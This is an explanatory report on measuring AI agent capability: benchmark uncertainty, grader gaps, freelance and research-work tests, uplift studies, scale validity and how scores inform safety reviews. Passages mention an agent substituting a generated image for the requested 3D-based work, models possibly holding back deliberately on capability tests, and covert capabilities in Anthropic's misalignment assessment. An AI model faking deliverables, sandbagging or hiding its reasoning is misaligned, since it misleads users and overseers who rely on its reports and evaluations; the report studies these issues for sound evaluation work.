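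The separate measures are more informative. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but some did much worse on requests that were reworded without a change in meaning. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These findings come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the τ-bench results depend on very few tasks.

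### What to publish with a score

A published score should come with enough detail for readers to judge both its precision and the agent's consistency:

- **Sample:** the number of tasks, task families and runs per task.
- **Interval:** a 95% interval and the sources of error it covers. Intervals for time horizons usually leave out errors in human times, and those of the Epoch Capabilities Index leave out the possibility that its formula is wrong.
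- **Comparisons:** paired differences between the leading agents with their own intervals, and results for each task so that others can compare further pairs.
- **Consistency:** the share of tasks the agent solved in every run, next to the average.
- **Grading:** how often the grader agreed with people on a random sample.

For the agent that passed 36 of the 66 tasks in all three runs and 12 in two of the three, the evaluator could write: "The agent passed 67% of its runs, with three runs per task. The 95% interval is 56% to 77%, which accounts for chance variation between runs and the choice of tasks. The agent solved 55% of tasks in all three runs."

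## Testing whether the score predicts performance elsewhere

A confidence interval describes how much an agent's score would vary on similar tasks, but a buyer or forecaster usually wants to know how the agent would do on different work. To find that out, an evaluator can use the aggregate score to predict results that did not go into it.

### Holding out a whole suite

The test has five steps:

1. Remove one suite from the aggregate, along with any other edition of it, and recalculate every agent's aggregate.
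2. Using only older agents, fit a curve that converts the aggregate into a score on the removed suite.
3. Use the curve to predict the newer agents' scores, and record the average error in percentage points.
4. Make the same predictions from a simple baseline, such as release date, and compare the errors.
5. Repeat the test for every other suite, and again when new models come out.

Nobody can tell how hard a suite is until some agents have been run on it, so step 2 needs a few results from the removed suite. Without them, the aggregate can predict how agents will rank on that suite but not their scores.

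In an invented example, agent A came out in January 2025, has an ability of 140 on a scale like the ECI's, and scored 20% on the removed suite. Agent B came out a year later, has an ability of 150, and scored 50%. The ECI's formula then gives the suite a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.139. Agent C came out in July 2026, has an ability of 158, and turns out to score 60%:

| Basis of the prediction | Predicted score for agent C | Error |
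|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 75% | 15 points |
| Release date | 67% | 7 points |

The aggregate correctly placed C above B, but release date did too, and its prediction was closer to the actual score. An aggregate that predicts no better than release date adds nothing to the prediction. Release date is a hard baseline to beat because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A real test would need many more agents, because two results determine the curve exactly and so can't show how well it fits.

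Another useful baseline is the score on the most similar suite, though even similar suites can rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, was about 25 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

Holding out single tasks is a much weaker test, because the remaining tasks have so much in common with the hidden ones. If an evaluator hides half of τ-bench's airline tasks, the visible half still has the same airline, policy, tools, simulated customers and grader. Even for the agent that does nothing, the score on a random half would predict the score on the other half quite well. Predictions within a suite can therefore be accurate because of a fault that its tasks share. Predictions also tend to get worse as tasks become less like the original ones, as ADeLe's did on new benchmarks.

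### Predicting agent suites from other tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried an early version of this test in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They condensed public models' results on ordinary question benchmarks into a few principal components, then used these to predict scores on agent suites. A curve fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores well. This was evidence that skill at answering questions and skill at acting in an environment had improved together, at least among the models of the time.

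*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. It then used release dates to predict models' Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, and used those ratings to predict scores on agent suites. For the start of 2026, it forecast that the best agents would pass 87% of SWE-bench Verified and that agents in simple scaffolds would pass 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81% in Anthropic's own test and about 74% in a deliberately minimal scaffold. The first forecast was about 6 points too high and the second about 20 points too low, so the method was much more accurate for the best agents than for agents in simple scaffolds.

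Other evidence also suggests that trends are easier to predict than levels. The one-year forecast by Ho and colleagues was only slightly too low. When METR estimated time horizons in fields other than software, it found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons on software tasks therefore give a reasonable idea of how fast horizons are growing in another field, but not of how long they are.

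The shape of the curve may not carry over either. METR's results had suggested that capabilities surge, with models going from almost always failing a kind of work to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a study that looked for such surges across thousands of real-world tasks. The MIT researchers found that capabilities rose quickly but more smoothly, and concluded that surges are the exception.

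### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

In software, researchers can compare a benchmark's grade directly with the judgement of people who would have to use the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's code with hidden tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

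The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (± 19 percentage points). Its time horizon was about an hour. Assuming a slope like GPT-5's, the time-horizon curve predicts a success rate of about 45% on a 1.3-hour task. This is close to the observed rate, but the uncertainty is so wide that a much worse prediction would also have fit.

METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's solutions, one per issue, to see whether a project could merge them into its code without substantial extra work. They judged that none was ready, though with only 15 attempts the true rate of mergeable solutions could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Even the four that passed the tests would have taken a person an estimated 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the average issue.

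| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Most of the gap came from work that the agent left undone and the grader did not check. Missing context is a less likely explanation, because the projects' discussions are public and METR considered the issues clear enough to solve without private knowledge. But METR put little effort into elicitation and thinks prompts written for each project might have helped. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

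METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the fixes. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified comes from this study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

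Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without it. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

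METR also converted both sets of grades into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the automatic tests are used but ties for last when the maintainers' decisions are used, partly because its code was lower quality than recent Claude models' code. The exact horizons are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and some of the horizons fall outside it. METR is confident only that the automatic tests greatly overstate the horizons.

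The gap has different causes depending on why the maintainers rejected a fix. If the fix did not solve the problem or broke other code, the tests had missed a real failure. If it worked but ignored the project's style, the grader was right to pass it, but the benchmark's standard was lower than the project's. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

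Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects may reject valid solutions because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed some of the failed fixes for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue.

The newest model in METR's review dates from September 2025, so the results can't show whether the gap has closed since. The trend within the study was unclear. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, but the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that led the field when they were released. Claude Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 suggests that newer agents still often fall short of maintainers' standards, though its tasks differ from those in METR's review.

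### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on work that clients had paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which most reviewers think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

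When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates in July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous best) | 4.2% |

Fable 5 thus succeeded on 38 projects, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way. Newer models have clearly narrowed the gap, but part of the gain may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models professional software that they could operate on screen, and added a second agent to criticise drafts until they improved. It also raised the budget from $30 per project in the original tests to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Nobody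 can say how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves without running the older models under the new conditions.

These results are a simple test of the time horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, close to the length of the median RLI project. If the horizon applied to freelance work, Opus 4.6 would succeed on about half of the projects, but it succeeded on only 4.2%. Even a horizon of 5 hours, the lower end of METR's original confidence interval, would imply a success rate of about a third.

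This doesn't contradict METR's results for software, but it shows that applying a software horizon to work in general can be badly misleading. Within the RLI, the time a project takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current agents can't transcribe music, which may be quick for a professional, but they can finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

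In the early results, the agents caused most of the failures. Scale Labs found poor quality in 46% of failed projects, incomplete work in 36%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 18%; some projects had more than one problem. Missing context probably played a small part, because the benchmark's designers checked that the files were complete and left out projects that required talking to the client.

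The grader becomes a problem if a model replaces the human reviewers. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched the reviewers' average on four older agents. It then used the judge on two models that had played no part in the adjustment:

| Model | Human reviewers | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

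The judge still ranked agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the new models' success rates by a factor of two to three. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on older agents would have considered it accurate. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of producing it from the 3D model that the client wanted. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, but AI judges, like the agents they grade, are weak at operating the software this requires.

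*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark of professional work, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean an agent could do a whole job.

### Ordinary work at a research organisation

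Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, including planning research projects and graphic design, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. When one of its researchers tried to automate his job in February 2026, the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

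The models met 65% of the grading criteria, which doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. If a task had ten criteria and an agent met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a report that misses a third of its requirements is still likely to need a lot of work.

This gap remains with newer models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks, including the two with the highest ECI, and none met the standard for an employee. The index can still help predict which model will do better, but a record score did not mean that a model's work would be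 acceptable.

Missing context is a more plausible cause here than in the RLI, because the agents have to gather much of the information themselves. Hong and colleagues also suggest several reasons why agents seem to do better on benchmarks in general than in real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, without asking how well a person would do. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train their models for the tests. Lee thinks the gap between benchmark results and real work could grow as agents take on work that lasts weeks or months, since the goals of such work often change and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

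### Whether people get more done

An agent can fail to finish a job and still save a person time, or finish much of it and waste the person's time on corrections. Researchers have to test people and AI together to measure how an agent affects people's work, which is often called uplift.

In METR's first large experiment, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Benchmark scores gave no reason to expect this slowdown, since leading models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The two results are compatible if developers had to spend a long time reviewing and repairing AI code, which the later studies of merging make more likely.

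METR started another experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result, but Becker and colleagues consider its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these developers benefited most from AI, the experiment would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

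The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

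This gap reflects the models more directly than the gaps in the other studies, because both groups had the same task and measure of success. The newer model also did better on the RLI, so both tests put the models in the same order. But the speed-up was measured on only one task, and a task whose result can be timed may suit agents better than most research does. The comparison also has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the slowdown of 2025 has become a speed-up.

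No aggregate score predicts the figure of 1.8 either. A model with twice the time horizon may not halve the time a person spends, because the person still has to choose what to try and check the results. Researchers could study the relationship by repeating the pilot with several models on several tasks, fitting a curve that predicts speed-up from aggregate score, and testing it on the next model.

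## Judging what the score says about general capability

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted to use the results to judge the much broader question of whether the model could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Reading an aggregate score as a measure of general capability is justified only if the tasks represent the wider range of work and one underlying ability explains most of the results, so that success on tested work carries over to untested work. To claim that one agent is more capable than another by a certain amount, or that progress has doubled in speed, the evaluator also needs a scale whose units mean the same thing at every level. Claiming only that agent A is more capable than agent B doesn't require such units.

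### Construct validity

General capability, like intelligence or coding ability, is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is said to measure. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test on empty roads would, or measure something else as well, as a maths exam in difficult English partly tests reading. Agent suites have both faults. METR's tasks leave out work with other people, and an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench.

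In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not clearly define it. In 27%, the designers had used questions that were convenient to obtain, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Convenient questions can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams taken without a calculator use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model can do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

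Averaging many benchmarks removes only some of these faults. A lenient grader in one coding suite partly offsets a strict grader in another, but if every coding suite leaves out maintaining old, badly documented programs, the average leaves it out too. An evaluator should therefore write down what the score is supposed to measure, then look for parts that no suite covers.

### Whether the tasks represent the work

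Lists of occupations are useful for finding such gaps. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto the 1,016 occupations in US labour data. The tasks were concentrated in programming, while most employment and economic value are elsewhere.

The European classification ESCO, which the OECD chapter describes, has about 13,500 skills in eight groups. An agent that can only operate a computer can do little of the work in four of them: assisting and caring, handling and moving, constructing, and working with machinery. Its score therefore describes digital work at best. Even within digital work, an evaluator cannot make up for missing tasks by changing the weights. If a suite has no tasks from legal practice, reweighting its coding results will not show how well an agent can draft a contract.

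Gaps in coverage matter more because agents are much better at some kinds of tasks than others. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks of scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found that time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields but differ greatly in length. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and mathematics tasks.

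An agent with a one-hour horizon on software tasks would therefore have had a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on tasks that involve clicking through an ordinary program. At one doubling every seven months, the shorter horizon would take roughly three to four years to reach an hour, though the gap has probably changed since 2025.

Automatic grading creates another bias. The tasks that a program can grade are also the easiest to train models on, so the tests are likely to cover the part of the work that agents do best. In its original time-horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

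Suppose a program can grade 40% of the tasks in a job. If an agent passes 80% of those and 30% of the rest, it can do half of the job, but it scores 80% on a suite made up of only the gradable tasks. Adding more gradable tasks makes the score more precise but brings it no closer to 50%. To correct it, the evaluator needs people to grade at least a sample of the other 60%.

### What the strong correlations mean

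Scores on different suites are correlated, so models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, which Epoch AI says is expected because the index is calculated from them.

One interpretation is that models have a real general ability. Training may teach them to follow instructions, break up problems and notice mistakes, which helps with almost any task. A model that improves at these skills would then improve even on tasks its developer never considered.

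The other interpretation is that separate abilities improve together because they have the same causes. Newer models tend to have more computing power behind them and better training data, and the leading companies all try to improve coding, mathematics and science. If so, improving a model's coding would not necessarily improve its mathematics or science.

Correlations across many years can't distinguish between these interpretations because, as Epoch AI notes, models as far apart as GPT-2 XL (2019) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. After Krakauer corrected for release date, a large common component remained, but developers' shared targets could explain much of it.

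The common component also depends on who takes the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares it with the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. He argues that both factors exist partly because human brains resemble one another and so do language models. He would expect the pattern to be much weaker if people took the AI benchmarks or models took the human tests.

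Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two interpretations:

- **Training experiments.** Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one further on coding and the other equally long on something else, then test both on unrelated work such as negotiation. If coding practice improved the unrelated work too, that would support a common ability. Such experiments are easier with AI than with people because, as Lewis notes, researchers can reset a model and alter it deliberately.
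- **Matched models.** If correlations stayed high among models of the same age, size and training budget, those three causes could not explain them.
- **Untargeted work.** A new suite in a field that no developer has trained for would show whether the aggregate still predicts which models do well.
- **Specialised models.** If a company put all its effort into one field, a common ability should raise its model's results elsewhere, while separate abilities should leave them behind.

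The choice between these interpretations may not matter much for an ordinary new model. As long as developers keep improving everything together, the aggregate will predict performance on other work whether or not a common ability exists. But if the correlations come from developers' choices, the prediction can fail when a developer improves some skills and not others.

### Whether the units are equal

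Even a score that puts agents in the right order may not show how far apart they are. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Bob gets 4, she is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call her 50% better. To compare the sizes of differences, an evaluator needs an interval scale, such as Celsius for temperature, on which each additional unit represents the same amount. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

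An invented example shows how this affects claims about progress. Models A, B and C come out a year apart and pass 50%, 73% and 88% of a set of tasks that take people one hour. The Rasch model measures ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The time horizons assume the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | First year's gain | Second year's gain |
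|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 73% | 88% | 23 points | 15 points |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 3.4 hours | 11.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 8.2 hours |

The results are the same in every row, but progress slows on the first scale, stays constant on the second and speeds up on the third. METR's real data show a similar pattern. Lewis found that each additional 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's suite corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in tasks passed appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

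Treating those hours as amounts of capability leads to an odd conclusion. METR's corrected 50% horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, so its release would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

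The ECI has a different problem in that the data can't determine the right spacing for its scale. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that converts ability into expected scores, but in Ho and colleagues' data, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The choice makes little difference to the broad trend, as Lewis acknowledges, but it can change the gaps between particular models.

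Lewis is more worried about how benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want to separate the best current models, so they write tests in the areas where those models are improving. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. This could explain why the ECI's trend steepened in 2024. METR's suite also changes, from very short software tasks to longer ones, and its trend steepened at about the same point. If benchmark changes caused both shifts, the two measures are not independent evidence of an acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, shows no acceleration, which fits this explanation, but Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Progress could have sped up at the same time as benchmarks changed.

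The strongest technical reply uses the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question, however hard it is, which gives the unit a definite meaning. The ECI lacks this property because it needs a separate slope for each benchmark, but someone could in theory build an index from benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis accepts the mathematics but objects that the index would still measure only success at answering questions.

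A reader offers a more practical answer in a comment on his essay. Engineers choose an outcome they care about, find measurements that predict it, and keep checking that the prediction still works. A company could do the same by recording how many hours its staff spend correcting the work of agents with different scores. If agents that score five index points higher need two fewer hours of correction a week, across the range of scores the company uses, then the difference is meaningful to that company even if nobody finds a natural unit of capability.

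This seems the best way to use the scales, but it doesn't support general claims about how fast AI is progressing. Someone who says that AI progress is accelerating should show the trend on at least two scales, such as log-odds and working time, and explain why one suits the question better.

### One number or a profile

A profile gives a separate score for each ability, so evaluators don't need to assume a single general ability. The best-known recent example comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and makes each worth 10 points out of 100.

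| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total of 57 suggests that GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI. The profile shows that it matched an educated adult in mathematics and writing but could not store new long-term memories. Getting better at mathematics would not help it remember a colleague's instructions from last week.

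Fourati (2025) criticises the total in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* because a plain average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas general intelligence should require adequate ability in every area. Fourati combines several kinds of average, including some that low scores pull down sharply, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean would give it zero. The profile is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is about how to summarise it.

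The choice of abilities is also open to criticism. The OECD chapter, which predates Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, warns against applying human classifications directly to AI, since they may group two abilities only because the two happen to be correlated in humans. Carroll's version of the theory, for example, has one factor for both storing and retrieving long-term memories, but GPT-5 scored 0 on storage and 4 on retrieval. The chapter recommends separating two abilities whenever a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

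It also questions whether processing speed is an ability at all. The doubt is stronger for AI because, as Lewis points out, a company can make the same model answer faster by giving it more computing power. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%, so this objection affects how to interpret the profile more than it affects the total.

A profile still depends on good tests of each ability, and ten points for hearing are not obviously equal to ten for mathematics. It can also miss an agent's failure to combine abilities in work that needs several at once. But readers can see which abilities are low and decide whether their purpose requires them.

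### When a safety decision depends on the score

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, METR researchers reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

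If limited capability is the main reason for calling a model safe, the most serious error is to underestimate what the model can do. A poor scaffold, too small a budget or a success recorded as a failure makes it look weaker than it is, which could hide a danger. A lenient grader or a contaminated task makes it look stronger, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. An inflated score for an older model can also do harm, because it makes the next model's improvement look smaller than it was.

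To show that a model cannot do some dangerous kind of work, evaluators need tasks that it fails. They can then argue that the dangerous work is at least as hard as those tasks and requires the same abilities. The argument also assumes that the model failed because it lacked the ability, not because a tool broke or the model deliberately held back.

Hard tasks are becoming scarce as models get stronger. Among the 38 software tasks, Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, and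 on some additional evidence from Anthropic.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's assessments of automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. By August, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, and the company had become less confident in its rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

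A general score can also miss an improvement in the one skill that matters. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Model 2, an unreleased model covered in the August report, is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. Some of the 12.5-point gap may be noise, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5. Even so, someone deciding whether AI could speed up AI research would learn more from this test than from the ECI.

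An aggregate score may not cover some relevant abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its misalignment argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving visible signs. The report lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than believed among its limitations. A model could gain such abilities without passing any more coding or science tasks, so evaluators have to test for them separately.

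Narrower scores can have gaps too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index more relevant to hacking than the general ECI. But an attacker has to find a weakness and then write code that exploits it, and most of the benchmarks test only the second step. The index could therefore overstate the danger of a model that is excellent at writing exploits but poor at finding weaknesses, and understate the danger of one with the opposite strengths.

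The problem of units also arises when a company uses a trend to decide whether AI is accelerating its own development. According to *Overview*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, the company's ECI trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. Anthropic attributed the steeper trend to advances by human researchers and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

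If a twofold acceleration triggered extra safeguards, the lowest of these estimates would fall just short of the threshold and the highest would far exceed it. Changing the scale could change the estimates again. In the three-model example, the second year's gain was 0.65 times the first year's in pass rate, equal to it in log-odds, and 3.4 times as large in hours. A company that plans to act on such a ratio should choose the scale and the method for placing the bend before it tests the next model.
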